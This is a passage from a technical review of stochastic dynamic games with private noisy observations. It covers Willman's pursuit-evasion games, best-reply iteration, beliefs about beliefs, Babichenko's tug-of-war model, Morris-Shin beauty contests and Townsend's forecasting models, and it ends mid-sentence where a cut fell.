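Each player applies the full-information gain to m, the value of x that both players expected, and a different gain to the gap between its own reading and the reading it expected. If x happens to equal m and both measurement errors happen to be zero, there is no gap, and the players move exactly as they would if they could see x.

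Willman shows that longer games also have this property, called certainty coincidence: when the initial estimate is correct and every noise term is zero, the game follows the same path as the full-information game. This happens because the noise in one player's instrument acts like a random shock in the other player's control problem, and a single controller with linear dynamics and quadratic costs can plan as if future shocks will be zero.

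The property describes how the players behave when nothing unexpected happens, but not how strongly they should react to a surprise, so it is not enough to construct the equilibrium. The noisy game may also have no solution even when the full-information game has one.

### A second move

Willman (1969), in *On a Class of Stochastic Pursuit-Evasion Games*, calls the one-move example misleadingly simple, because each player can estimate the state there without knowing the other's rule. In the two-move version,

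x₁ = x₀ + u₀ − v₀ and x₂ = x₁ + u₁ − v₁

The cost is the expected value of ½·(x₂² + b·u₀² + b·u₁² − c·v₀² − c·v₁²). Each player takes a new reading before each move and remembers the old one, but never sees the other's readings or moves.

Suppose the evader's first move is v₀ = h₀·(x₀ + w), where w is the noise in its first reading. Then

x₁ = (1 − h₀)·x₀ + u₀ − h₀·w

The pursuer knows u₀ and can allow for it. But what it can infer about x₀ from its second reading depends on the evader's control gain h₀, which also determines how much of the evader's noise has entered the state. The pursuer therefore cannot design its estimator without knowing h₀, so estimation and control are no longer separate.

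Willman computes the gains by repeated best replies. He guesses a rule for each player, finds the best reply to each, and then finds the best replies to those. If the rules stop changing, each is a best reply to the other. With b = 1, c = 2 and noise of variance 0.01 in every reading, the procedure gives

u₀ = −0.496·z_p0 and u₁ = −0.200·z_p0 − 0.400·z_p1

v₀ = −0.251·z_e0 and v₁ = −0.103·z_e0 − 0.199·z_e1

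where z_p0 and z_p1 are the pursuer's two readings, and z_e0 and z_e1 are the evader's.

With such accurate instruments, the players behave almost as they would with full information. The full-information rules are −0.5x₀ and then −0.667x₁ for the pursuer, and −0.25x₀ and then −0.333x₁ for the evader. The first moves match these. The rules for the second moves seem very different, but when there is no noise, x₁ = 0.75x₀, so the pursuer's −0.2x₀ − 0.4x₁ and the full-information −0.667x₁ both equal −0.5x₀.

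Nothing random happens to the state between moves, so each player still uses its first reading to help locate x₁. The pursuer's first reading also helps it estimate the evader's first reading, which the evader will use again for its second move.

Willman also reports whether the gains settled within 100 rounds of best replies:

| Noise variance, pursuer | Noise variance, evader | Pursuer's effort cost, b | Evader's effort cost, c | Result |
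|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 2 | Settled |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Did not settle |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Settled |
| 10 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Did not settle |

When the gains settled, they were accurate to three figures after about twenty rounds, and the starting guess seemed to make no difference.

Willman shows that the pursuer can keep the cost finite even when the gains do not settle. The full-information game has a solution in all four cases, so the pursuer can do this by applying the full-information rule directly to its readings. It remains unknown whether the two cases with unsettled gains have an equilibrium.

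The one-move game shows how repeated best replies can fail to reach an equilibrium that exists, and why extra noise can help. If both players see x and the evader's effort cost is reduced from 3 to 1.2, the game has an equilibrium with gains of −0.857 and −0.714, but the evader's best reply is v = −5(x + u). An error of 0.01 in the pursuer's gain then leads to an error of 0.05 in the evader's gain and 0.025 in the pursuer's next gain, so the error grows by a factor of 2.5 in each round. If both players' readings instead have noise of variance 1, each player responds half as strongly, the factor falls to 0.625, and the gains settle. This is probably why the third case in the table settled and the second did not.

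### Estimating everything the opponent has seen

In a longer game, the evader keeps using its old readings, so the pursuer wants an estimate of each one. The number of estimates grows with each move and becomes infinite in continuous time. Willman tried to replace them with a finite set and failed. He concluded that the equilibrium rules appear to be infinite-dimensional, but did not prove it.

Certainty coincidence suggests an approximation. Willman rewrites each player's rule as the full-information rule applied to that player's current estimate, plus corrections that are zero unless noise has pushed the game off its expected path. Only the corrections require the infinite list, so simplifying them might not hurt performance much.

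Willman tests this on an interception that lasts ten units of time. The pursuer and evader approach each other on a near-collision course, and each controls its sideways acceleration. The pursuer has a smaller penalty for effort and more accurate instruments. The situation reduces to one number, the distance by which the pursuer would miss if both stopped manoeuvring.

He judges each approximate rule by its worst case. For a pursuer's rule, this is the highest cost that an evader who knows the rule can cause. For an evader's rule, it is the lowest cost that a pursuer who knows the rule can achieve. If the game has an equilibrium, its cost must lie between these two figures.

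| Estimates each player keeps | Evader can guarantee at least | Pursuer can guarantee at most |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted miss | 8.56 | 20.3 |
| The predicted miss and the opponent's estimation error | 15.5 | 18.2 |

The additional estimate, a second-order belief, narrows the range from 11.7 to 2.7. With both estimates, the pursuer's guaranteed cost is at most 17 per cent above the equilibrium cost, and the evader's is at most 15 per cent below it.

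The rules with a single estimate can also fail badly if the weight given to new readings is poorly chosen. Willman first set this weight as if the opponent could see the state perfectly and would use the full-information rule. The evader could then make the cost infinite against the pursuer's rule, because the pursuer had become too confident in its estimate. The evader's own rule guaranteed a cost of only 2.7, because the evader overestimated what the pursuer knew and made too little effort to escape. The figures in the table come from a direct search for better weights.

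### The regress as an algorithm

*Best Response Convergence for Zero-sum Stochastic Dynamic Games* (Guan, Shames and Summers, 2025) uses repeated best replies to show exactly how the estimators grow. The game has a state of n numbers and never ends, and the players care about its average cost per period.

The evader starts by doing nothing, so the pursuer faces the ordinary one-controller LQG problem. The pursuer's best reply uses a Kalman filter with n estimates, one for each component of the state.

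If the pursuer keeps to this rule, its estimates follow known linear equations and affect the state through its moves. The evader can therefore treat them as n more hidden variables. It faces another ordinary LQG problem, now with 2n variables, and its best reply uses a Kalman filter to estimate both the state and the pursuer's estimates of the state.

When the pursuer replies again, it must estimate the state and all 2n of the evader's estimates, for a total of 3n. By round k, the pursuer keeps (2k − 1)·n estimates and the evader keeps 2k·n. If the state consists of two positions and two velocities, the pursuer keeps 76 estimates in the tenth round and the evader keeps 80.

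Each step is a standard calculation, and each reply is optimal against the opponent's previous rule, even if nonlinear rules are allowed. But every reply makes the opponent's next problem larger, so the process never ends with a finite list of estimates.

In the experiments, the extra estimates soon make almost no difference. Guan and colleagues test a system whose state is two numbers, with the evader's effort weighted 7.5 times as heavily as the pursuer's. The value of the objective function settles within a few rounds. They report the same pattern in all of 1,000 randomly generated systems whose state is a single number.

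To explain this, they measure how much influence each player has over the growing list of variables. The controllability Gramian is a matrix that shows how far a player's moves can shift each combination of variables. The observability Gramian shows how strongly each combination affects the player's measurements. A small eigenvalue of the controllability Gramian corresponds to a combination that is hard to move, and a small eigenvalue of the observability Gramian to one that is hard to detect. Hankel singular values combine the two matrices, and a small one means that the player cannot easily both move and detect the combination.

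| Share in the 1,000 random systems | Below 10⁻⁵ | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability eigenvalues | 74% | 55–56% |
| Observability eigenvalues | 75–76% | 56% |
| Hankel singular values | 78% | 20–37% |

Most of the added beliefs about beliefs are therefore nearly impossible to influence through play or to learn about from measurements. The Hankel values are better evidence of this than the Gramian eigenvalues, which change with the units of the variables. Fewer Hankel values fall below 10⁻¹⁰, but this may only reflect rounding. Each is the square root of a computed eigenvalue, so an error of 10⁻¹⁶ in the eigenvalue can become one of 10⁻⁸ in the Hankel value.

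### What the decay does not prove

Guan and colleagues also prove a theorem about this decay. If a ratio calculated from the system's eigenvalues is small, a simpler matrix approximates the controllability Gramian, with an error below a stated bound. The theorem covers only a single round of replies in systems that are stable before the replying player acts. It does not show that the ratio will be small, so one has to calculate it for each system. The bound loosens as the number of variables grows.

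More importantly, the theorem is about the Gramian, not the cost. It does not show that best replies converge, or that a player who ignores higher-order beliefs loses only a limited amount. Guan and colleagues conclude that short lists of estimates can closely approximate an equilibrium. This is a reasonable reading of the experiments, but the theorem does not establish it.

The choice of systems probably also made convergence more likely. Guan and colleagues scaled the random systems to be stable without any control and penalized the evader's effort heavily enough to keep the cost bounded. In the one-move game, a heavy penalty on the evader's effort is what makes the best replies converge. Willman's two failures occurred when the two players' effort was penalized equally. A thousand successes with a heavily penalized evader may therefore be weak evidence of convergence for evenly matched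 players or in larger systems.

Other work offers some support. In Willman's interception example, which has unstable dynamics, a second-order belief was also enough to get close to equilibrium. In Bernhardt and colleagues' model of speculators, the exact trading rule has infinitely many terms, but most of the profit comes from the latest few signals.

### Taking the opponent's estimate to equal one's own

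Guan and colleagues' 2026 paper uses a shortcut in which each player assumes that the opponent's estimate equals its own. This stops the regress at the start, so each player keeps only n estimates.

The algorithm begins with a guess for both players' control gains. A forward pass uses these gains to calculate the players' filters date by date, including how accurate their estimates will be and how the estimates should respond to new readings. A backward pass then holds the filters fixed and calculates new control gains, starting from the last date. The algorithm repeats the two passes until the filters and gains stop changing. In the version without a final date, it alternates single forward and backward steps. Guan and colleagues show that it converges in their examples but do not prove that it always does.

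In the forward pass, the best filter can depend on how the players' errors affect the cost, whereas a single controller does best with the most accurate estimate whatever its costs are.

One step in the forward pass looks doubtful. Both players start from the same estimate, and the same random shocks affect the state they both track, so their errors should be correlated from the beginning. The published equations, however, treat the initial errors and the new shocks as uncorrelated between players. The formula for the average cost does include the common shock, so the problem affects the choice of filters more than the cost calculated for them.

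In Willman's one-move game, a player who assumes the opponent shares its estimate arrives at certainty equivalence. It solves the full-information game at that estimate, which gives gains of −0.3 and −0.1 on the readings. The evader therefore fails to account for the pursuer probably reacting less than it would if it had the evader's estimate.

Guan and colleagues compare the algorithm with repeated best replies in a two-dimensional pursuit game. Each player measures the other's relative position and controls its own acceleration. The three cases also differ in the size of the penalty on the evader's effort.

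| Players' instruments | Cost if the evader does nothing | Cost with unlimited beliefs | Cost with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate | 0.002625 | 0.002895 | 0.002872 |
| Pursuer's accurate, evader's almost useless | 0.001092 | 0.001092 | 0.001193 |
| Pursuer's almost useless, evader's accurate | 3.8583 | 4.0241 | 3.8623 |

The reported gaps between the last two columns are 1, 8 and 4 per cent, although the paper's own formula gives about 9 per cent for the second case. These figures make the shortcut look better than it is, because the pursuer would incur most of the cost even if the evader did nothing.

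The amount the evader adds is more informative. When the instruments are equally accurate, the evader adds 0.000270 with unlimited beliefs and 0.000247 with the shortcut, a good match. When only the evader has accurate instruments, it adds 0.166 with unlimited beliefs but only 0.004 with the shortcut. The gain of 0.166 looks like the advantage Behn and Ho found for a fully informed player. An evader can exploit the pursuer's errors only if it recognises that the pursuer's estimate differs from its own, which the shortcut rules out.

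With unlimited beliefs, the evader knows too little to affect the cost when only the pursuer has accurate instruments. With the shortcut, the pursuer seems to prepare as if the evader were well informed, and this raises the pursuer's cost.

The algorithm is fast enough to explore how information and manoeuvrability trade off. Starting from the case with equally accurate instruments, Guan and colleagues reduce the pursuer's control in one direction by 30 per cent, which raises the cost from 0.0029 to 0.0038. Making the pursuer's measurements in that direction much noisier, with a variance of 50 instead of 1, raises it to 0.0076. With the noisier measurements, the cost is still 0.0055 even if the pursuer has 50 per cent more control in that direction, so poor information can outweigh better manoeuvrability. The exact figures are less certain because the shortcut performs worst when the instruments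 are unequal.

The comparison between the two methods also leaves out what a player could gain by abandoning the shortcut while its opponent keeps using it. Two pairs of rules can have similar costs even though one of them is easy to exploit. Willman's worst-case test from 1969 would measure this gain, and it requires computing only one more best reply for each player. In the one-move game, the shortcut gives a cost of 0.430. An evader who abandons it can raise the cost to 0.441, while a pursuer who does so can lower the cost only to 0.429. The pursuer therefore loses almost nothing by keeping the shortcut, and nearly all the loss falls on an evader who assumes that the pursuer sees what it sees. Guan and colleagues do not report this test for their longer games.

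## Two players pushing one hidden state toward opposite targets

In the pursuit games, every round of best replies gave the opponent something new to estimate. Babichenko avoids this by having the players form beliefs about the random shocks behind everything that has happened. The list of shocks stays the same whatever rules the players adopt.

The main example is a tug-of-war over a single number X. Two players push it at rates D₁ and D₂ while random shocks disturb it:

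dX = (D₁ + D₂)·dt + σ·dW₀

Player i sees neither X nor the other player's pushes, only a private stream of readings

dYᵢ = √Pᵢ·X·dt + dWᵢ

The noises W₀, W₁ and W₂ are independent, and Pᵢ is the precision of player i's instrument. If X stood still for one unit of time, a player whose instrument had a precision of 20 could locate it with an error variance of 1/20. Each player's loss per unit of time is the squared distance between X and that player's target, plus rᵢ·Dᵢ² for effort. Player 1's target is +1 and player 2's is −1, but the game isn't zero-sum, because both would save effort if both pushed less.

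### Estimating shocks instead of the state

Player 1 cannot predict player 2 from an estimate of X alone. If X is probably at 0.5, either a shock or player 1's own pushes may have raised it there, and player 2 will respond differently in each case. Each player therefore keeps, at every moment, an estimate of every earlier shock, including the noise in both instruments. Babichenko calls this the noise state. A player can calculate its estimate of X from the noise state but cannot do the reverse.

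In the earlier comparison with poker, the shocks correspond to the shuffled deck, but here new cards keep arriving, and the players' rules affect how much each card reveals.

In the earlier example of two readings, player 1 can calculate beliefs about beliefs from its estimates of the shocks. The three shocks are the state x and the measurement errors v₁ and v₂, all with variance 1. Player 1 reads x + v₁ = 2 and estimates x, v₁ and v₂ at 1, 1 and 0. Everyone knows that player 2 estimates the state as (x + v₂)/2, so player 1 substitutes its own estimates and expects player 2's estimate to be 0.5. Player 2's expectation of player 1's estimate is (x + v₂)/4, which player 1 expects to be 0.25 by the same substitution. Each higher level uses another known formula in the same shocks, so player 1 doesn't have to estimate any new unknowns.

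In the continuous game, the players use rules of the form

Dᵢ(t) = D̄ᵢ(t) + ∫₀ᵗ Dᵢ(t, u)·dŴᵢ(t, u)

The first term is a planned push, which is also the average push. In the second term, dŴᵢ(t, u) is player i's current estimate of the shocks at the earlier time u, and Dᵢ(t, u) is how strongly the player responds to that estimate. A surprising reading leads the player to revise its estimates of old shocks as well as new ones. The size of each revision depends on X̃ᵢ(t, u), the part of the earlier shock's effect on X that player i has not yet inferred.

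All these response functions are fixed before play begins, so the players can combine them to any depth, and the method includes every order of belief. This requires a much larger description. With one controller and 100 dates, the rule for this X consists of 100 gains. Here it needs a weight for every pair of an action date and an earlier or simultaneous shock date, or 5,050 weights for each of the three noises. The representation is exact, but the computed results are approximate because a computer has to approximate the continuous functions on such a grid.

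Sometimes a shorter description exists. If the game never ends and its conditions stay constant, the weights depend only on how long ago each shock occurred. Babichenko notes that the form of these weights then shows whether a finite list of estimates would suffice.

### The price of a shifted belief

If player 1 pushes slightly harder than its rule prescribes, player 2 mistakes the extra push for a shock and pushes back. Player 1 has to take this into account.

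Let H₁ be the marginal cost to player 1 of a slightly higher X (halved, to remove a factor of 2). Player 1's best push is minus its expected value of H₁, divided by r₁. Working backward from the end of the game, where H₁ is zero if there is no final payoff,

dH₁/dt = −(X − 1) − V₁

V₁ = P₂·∫₀ᵗ X̃₂(t, u)·h₁(t, u)·du

With a single controller, the right side of the first equation would have only its first term. The second term, V₁, is the information wedge. It multiplies the precision of player 2's instrument by how much a surprise would change player 2's estimate of each past shock, and by h₁, player 1's loss from that change. The loss is larger when player 2 responds strongly to the change in belief, smaller when player 2's later readings will soon correct the error, and zero at the end, when no time remains to act on it.

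The wedge is zero if player 2 has no readings or never reacts to them, or if the players' actions do not affect X.

A two-move game shows the wedge's effect. The state starts at 0. Player 1 pushes it by a, and a random shock w brings it to a + w. Player 2 then takes a noisy reading of the state and makes the final push. Each player's loss is the squared distance between the final state and its target, plus the square of its own push. Player 2's best reply is to push by half the distance from its estimate of the state to its target, −1. So if player 2 revises its estimate by a fraction k of any surprise in its reading, it cancels a fraction k/2 of any unexpected extra push by player 1. The losses in the table leave out the random shocks.

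| Player 2's weight on its reading, k | Player 1's push | Player 2's average push | Player 1's loss | Player 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | −0.91 | 1.86 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.80 | 1.80 | 1.28 |

Here the wedge makes player 1 push less when player 2 can see the result, so player 2 has less to undo. Even player 1 gains from this visibility, although the state ends farther from player 1's target.

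### Why the best rule depends on the instruments

If separation held, player 1 in the two-move game would push by 0.60 regardless of how accurately player 2's instrument measured the hidden state. Player 1's actual push depends on that accuracy.

A single controller's response to a shock depends only on how much of the shock's effect remains in the state. If two old shocks have each left X higher by 0.5, the controller treats them alike. A player with a rival must also consider which of the two the rival has noticed, because the rival will already be acting on that one. Changing a player's precision therefore changes the players' rules as well as the estimates they apply them to.

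Something close to certainty equivalence still holds, because each player, given the rival's rule, chooses the expected value of the push it would make if it knew every shock. But the rival's rule depends on how precise both players' information is, so the players cannot solve the full-information game first and then insert their estimates.

Babichenko gives an example where σ is 0.5, the game lasts one unit of time, effort costs are 0.1 for both players, and the two instruments have a total precision of 20. In equilibrium, the average pushes depend on how the players divide this total, whereas under certainty equivalence they would be the same for any division.

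This seems to conflict with Willman's certainty coincidence, in which the average path doesn't depend on the noise. But Willman's games are zero-sum, so the opponent's average action is already the worst one for the player, and a small change in it has no first-order effect on the player's cost. The average wedge is therefore zero, although the wedge still affects how the players respond to surprises. In Babichenko's game, the only effort that enters a player's cost is its own, so a small change in the rival's average push does have a first-order effect.

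### Denying information to the less efficient player

In the next example, effort costs 0.05 for player 1 and 0.2 for player 2. An outside planner divides the total precision of 20 between them. One might expect a trade-off, since player 1 moves the state more efficiently but an informed player 2 would restrain it.

Babichenko finds that the trade-off hardly exists. When player 1 gets all the precision, the players' average total effort falls by nearly half, and player 2's share falls almost to zero. The average state moves farther from zero, toward player 1's target, but the drop in effort outweighs this. Giving all the precision to player 2 is the worst division, because player 1 then pushes hard, since effort carries little penalty, and player 2 sees the result and pushes back sharply.

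The wedge in player 2's equation contains player 1's precision rather than player 2's, which suggests that player 2 gives up mainly because player 1 can see and undo whatever it does. Babichenko calls player 2's giving up "information starvation" and attributes it to a lack of readings, but player 2 can calculate its average push before the game starts, without any readings.

A limiting case that can be solved by hand supports this. Suppose the game is very long and each player either sees X exactly or sees nothing. If a rival's reactions make an extra push fade at rate K, the best average push is the distance from the player's target divided by r·K. If only one player sees X, that player reacts at rate 1/√r and holds the average state at its own target. The table gives the average losses per unit of time, again without the random shocks.

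| Who sees X | Average state | Size of each player's push | Player 1's loss | Player 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.93 | 2.5 | 0.31 | 4.92 |
| Only player 1 | 1.00 | 2.2 | 0.25 | 5.00 |
| Only player 2 | −1.00 | 17.9 | 20 | 64 |

As in Babichenko's example, the worst arrangement is the one where only player 2 sees X. But once player 1 sees X exactly, hiding it from player 2 makes player 2 slightly worse off. Babichenko's conclusion that both players benefit therefore probably depends on the total precision being fixed, so that any precision taken from player 2 goes to player 1.

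Babichenko compares the result to Thomas Schelling's observation about the game of chicken, where a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. A player who visibly cannot respond has likewise made a commitment. The other player has to know this, since the equilibrium assumes that both players know both precisions. If a planner secretly blinded player 2, player 1's behaviour would not change.

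The choice of instruments is also easier to analyse when the planner makes it than when players choose their own. A player with a sharper instrument gets different readings and cannot reconstruct what a blunter one would have shown. It therefore cannot simply repeat its old behaviour, which is the fallback economists usually rely on to show that more information is worth having. Babichenko suggests modelling the choice as adding independent sources, because a player who adds a source keeps everything it had before.

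### Sharing the readings

Babichenko compares players who keep their readings private with players who share them all, holding player 1's signal parameter at 3 and varying player 2's. Sharing makes both players better off whether they have opposite targets or both want X at 0, but the gain is about ten times larger when the targets are opposite.

Better estimation alone would not explain such a difference. Babichenko attributes nearly all the gain to strategy, arguing that sharing stops the players from manipulating each other's beliefs. That explanation seems incomplete, because if the players share their readings but still can't see each other's pushes, a hidden push still looks like a shock and the wedge does not vanish. To rule out this kind of deception, the players would also have to see each other's pushes.

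The two-move game suggests another explanation, that better-informed rivals restrain each other. Suppose effort costs 0.1 for both players, X starts at 0, and the game lasts one unit of time with no final payoff. Each player loses about 3.3 through effort if neither has any readings, and about 1.1 through average effort if both see X exactly. The average state is 0 in both cases, so the extra effort without readings achieves nothing. When both players want X at 0 and it starts there, they have no opposing average efforts to reduce, so sharing information can only help them respond to shocks.

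### Which parts are proved

In the May 2026 revision, Babichenko states that any consistent set of these linear rules is a Nash equilibrium even when players can deviate to nonlinear rules. The only restrictions are that a player must base its actions on its own readings and keep its expected squared effort finite. As in Vasal and Anastasopoulos's game, the best reply to a linear rule is linear. Babichenko leaves open whether there are also equilibria in which both players use nonlinear rules.

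Whether an equilibrium exists is less settled. An earlier version of the paper included two theorems that the latest version omits. According to the first, repeated best replies in a sufficiently short game converge to an equilibrium, which is the only one with linear rules of bounded strength. According to the second, at least one such equilibrium exists in a game of any length.

The argument for short games is standard, but the sketch for long games has a gap. It needs a limit on the strength of the rules such that best replies to rules within the limit also stay within it. Its estimates grow exponentially with both that limit and the length of the game, so a long game may have no such limit. Uniqueness in long games is also unproved, and the only evidence for it is numerical. For every set of parameters tested, repeated best replies reached the same result from several starting points.

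The general equations allow any number of players and a state with many components. They require every player to prefer the state close to some target, so they do not cover Willman's pursuit games, where the evader wants the pursuer to miss by as much as possible. An earlier version of the paper also applied the method to insider traders whose signals differ in precision and keep arriving, a case that Foster and Viswanathan's symmetry argument doesn't cover.

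The computed results have a much narrower basis, one game with two players and a single number as the state. The examples of dividing precision all use the same noise, length and total precision. The restraint effect probably has the same sign in other contests where rivals push back against what they see. But the halving of effort and the tenfold difference in the gains from sharing may be specific to this example, since no one has computed others.

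## Large populations that forecast the average forecast

In Babichenko's tug-of-war, one player's push shifts what the other believes about past shocks, but in a market with thousands of participants, no one's action is large enough to do that. If each of n firms sees only the average output, a firm that makes one extra unit raises the average by 1/n, so its influence on the others' beliefs fades as n grows. Economists usually model the limit directly, with a population so large that no single member affects anything the others see. In *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Tests of Present Value Models*, Kasa, Walker and Whiteman (2011) write of such a market that "nothing you do can influence the expectations of others".

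Without a signalling incentive, each player takes average behaviour as given and again faces a one-controller problem. Players still need beliefs about beliefs, because average behaviour depends on what everyone else expects, and predicting it means predicting those expectations.

### Guessing the average guess

In 1936 John Maynard Keynes compared professional investors to readers entering a newspaper contest, in which the prize goes to whoever picks the faces closest to the average choice. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, study a game with the same motive. Each player wants an action close to an unknown state θ and also close to the average action ā. Player i's best choice is

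aᵢ = (1 − r)·Eᵢ[θ] + r·Eᵢ[ā]

where r, between 0 and 1, is the weight on coordination. Averaging this rule over the population, with Ē for the average expectation, gives

ā = (1 − r)·Ē[θ] + r·Ē[ā]

The average action appears on both sides. Replacing the ā on the right by the whole expression, again and again, leaves

ā = (1 − r)·( Ē[θ] + r·Ē[Ē[θ]] + r²·Ē[Ē[Ē[θ]]] + … )

The average action is therefore a weighted sum of higher-order expectations. The weights add up to 1, and each is r times the one before.

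Suppose everyone sees the same public signal y, and each player i also sees a private signal xᵢ. The two signals are equally precise, and there is no other information about θ. Player i then estimates θ as the midpoint of xᵢ and y. As in the earlier example with two readings, each further level of expectation halves the weight on the private signal, because player i has to use its own estimate in place of θ. Player i therefore predicts the average estimate by putting a weight of 1/4 on xᵢ and 3/4 on y.

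| Order of expectation | Weight in the action (r = 0.5) | Weight on the private signal | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Second | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.063 |
| Third | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| Fourth | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.004 |
| All orders | 1 | | 0.333 |

A player who only wanted to estimate θ would put a weight of 1/2 on the private signal. With a coordination weight of 0.5, the player puts 1/3 on the private signal and 2/3 on the public signal.

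There is a quicker way to the same answer. If everyone puts weight w on the private signal, the average action is w·θ + (1 − w)·y, and player i's prediction of it has weight w/2 on xᵢ. The best reply then has a weight of 1/4 + w/4, which equals w only when w is 1/3. With precisions τₓ for the private signal and τ_y for the public one, the general formula is

w = (1 − r)·τₓ / (τ_y + (1 − r)·τₓ)

Players act as if they were only estimating θ and the precision of their private signals were multiplied by 1 − r.

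Players all put too much weight on the public signal, so when it is wrong, they all make the same mistake. In Morris and Shin's version, the coordination part of the payoff is zero-sum, so welfare depends only on how close actions are to θ. Suppose r = 0.75 and private signals have an error variance of 1. Without a public signal, the average squared error is 1. Adding a public signal with an error variance of 8 raises it to 1.33, although every player uses the signal rationally. The public signal reduces the average squared error only if it is more than half as precise as the private ones.

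This example is close to the worst case. Lars Svensson pointed out in 2006 that, for any r, making the public signal slightly more precise reduces welfare only if that signal is less than an eighth as precise as the private signals. If r is 1/2 or less, more public information never reduces welfare. Central banks and statistical offices are rarely that much worse informed than the average firm, so the game's reputation as an argument for official secrecy seems undeserved.

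### Prices that forecast later prices

The players in Morris and Shin's game want to match one another because the payoffs say so. Stock-market traders have no such preference, but a trader who will sell tomorrow cares about tomorrow's price, which depends on what tomorrow's buyers expect. Allen, Morris and Shin (2006), in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, work out the consequences for an asset that pays θ after T trading dates. Each generation of traders buys at one date and sells at the next. Each trader sees past and current prices and a private signal about θ. Apart from a term for random supply and the traders' aversion to risk, the price at date t is

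p(t) = Ēₜ[ Ēₜ₊₁[ … Ē_T[θ] … ] ]

so today's price is the average forecast of tomorrow's average forecast, and so on up to the last date. Each trader's own forecasts obey the law of iterated expectations, but the average forecasts do not.

Suppose there are three trading dates, and everyone initially expects the asset to be worth 100, but it is worth 108. If private signals are as precise as this initial expectation and nobody learns from prices, the average trader values the asset at 104 on every date, but the price equals 104 only on the last. The price is 102 on the second date, because traders then expect the last price to be halfway between 100 and their own estimate of the asset's value, and it is 101 on the first date.

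Allen and colleagues prove that much of this pattern survives when traders learn from prices. On every date but the last, the price averaged over the random supply is farther from the true value than the average estimate is, and it approaches the true value in steps. To an outsider this looks like momentum, the tendency of recent price movements to continue. As traders become more averse to risk, they trade so cautiously that prices come to reveal nothing, and the average price path approaches the one in the example.

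The result depends on traders having short horizons. With two trading dates and very noisy supply, Allen and colleagues show that if traders hold the asset to the end, the average price is the same on both dates, so the delay disappears. They defend the result by arguing that the delay needs only some traders who may have to sell early, and they cite Bacchetta and van Wincoop's simulations of currency markets, in which the horizon made little difference.

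### Industries that watch one another's prices

Robert Townsend's model in *Forecasting the Forecasts of Others* (1983) is older than either of these and harder to solve, because the players learn from prices that their own forecasts have helped to produce. Firms in separate markets choose their capital one period ahead and incur a cost when they change it. Demand in each market is the sum of a persistent component θ, common to all markets, and a temporary component specific to that market. Firms see only the total for their own market, so they look at prices elsewhere for evidence about θ.

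Townsend starts with a case where firms in market 2 see the price in market 1, but firms in market 1 do not see the price in market 2. Firms in market 1 need only a Kalman filter. Firms in market 2 need a larger one that also tracks the capital and beliefs of firms in market 1, but nothing beyond that.

Even in this case, a temporary boom in one market can cause a small slump in another that has no real connection with it. With Townsend's numbers for low adjustment costs, if demand in market 1 rises by 1 for a single period, firms there wrongly raise their estimate of θ to 0.60, and firms in market 2 wrongly raise theirs to 0.28. Firms in market 1 then expand, and their price falls 0.39 below normal. Firms in market 2 can't see that expansion, so they blame the low price partly on weak demand. Their estimate of θ drops slightly below zero, and two periods later so does their own capital.

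If information flows both ways, the list no longer seems to end. Townsend lets firms in a large number of markets see the economy-wide average price with some error. That price depends on average capital, which depends on firms' past beliefs. To learn about θ from the price, a firm therefore has to estimate the average belief, the average estimate of the average belief, and so on. Townsend avoids the problem by assuming that all shocks become public after a fixed number of periods. With a delay of two periods, firms only have to estimate the latest two common demand shocks. Longer delays are more realistic but make the calculation larger.

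### How a price can end the regress

Pearlman and Sargent (2005), in *Knowing the Forecasts of Others*, showed that the regress vanishes from one of Townsend's models, in which two industries see each other's prices exactly. If the industries told each other their demand readings every period, capital in each would depend only on past readings, which both would know. When they see only prices, a firm in industry 1 that has worked out all the earlier readings can calculate industry 2's output, remove its effect from industry 2's price, and recover the latest reading. Firms therefore learn as much from prices as they would from sharing their readings, and both industries hold the same forecast of θ.

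QuantEcon's *Knowing the Forecasts of Others*, an online lecture with code, checks this numerically. It computes the outcome when the industries share their readings, then regresses the other industry's reading on a firm's own reading and that industry's price. The R² is 1, so a firm could predict the other industry's reading perfectly from those two variables.

In *Revisiting the Forecasts of Others*, Chahrour and Jurado (2024) show that Townsend's firms do have to forecast "the forecasts of others". Economists had for some years thought otherwise because of the earlier result. Chahrour and Jurado prove that, with any number of sectors, firms that see the average price exactly can learn all they need to know from it alone. Townsend's firms saw it with error, and in that version no finite list of variables describes the equilibrium, as Townsend had suspected.

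Firms may observe the wrong index even when there is no measurement error. If sectors differ in how strongly they respond to θ, the revealing index gives more weight to the more informative prices, and an index with other weights is in effect a noisy measure of the revealing one. Chahrour and Jurado give an example with three sectors whose demand responds to θ with strengths −1, 1 and 2. After a temporary rise in demand in sector 1, firms in sector 2 that see the revealing index suspect that θ has fallen, and they cut output. If they see the simple average instead, they suspect that θ has risen, and they increase output. The case with the endless list is probably more realistic, because published price indices are noisy and statisticians don't choose the weights to reveal θ.

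### Turning an endless list into one function

A player's rule in these models is a list of weights c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, one for each past shock. If no finite set of variables summarises the past, one has to find infinitely many weights at once. Kasa (2000), in *Forecasting the Forecasts of Others in the Frequency Domain*, treats the list as a single function instead:

C(z) = c₀ + c₁·z + c₂·z² + …

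Economists call this working in the frequency domain, because the function's values on the unit circle in the complex plane describe how strongly the rule responds to fast and slow fluctuations. The equilibrium conditions become one equation for an unknown function, and modellers do not have to guess beforehand which variables summarise the past.

The method also gives a test of what an observer can learn from prices. Suppose a price is p(t) = ε(t) + ½·ε(t−1), where the ε are independent shocks of equal variance. An observer can recover the latest shock as p(t) − ½·p(t−1) + ¼·p(t−2) − …, because the weights on older prices shrink towards zero. If the price is p(t) = ε(t) + 2·ε(t−1), the same calculation gives weights of 1, −2, 4, −8, …, which grow without bound. Past prices do not reveal the shocks when the polynomial formed from the price's coefficients has a zero inside the unit circle,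 as 1 + 2z does at z = −½. The zero of 1 + ½z is at z = −2, outside the circle.

An observer of the second price can still forecast it. It has the same variances and correlations as 2·w(t) + w(t−1), where w(t) is the observer's own surprise at date t. In terms of the true shocks,

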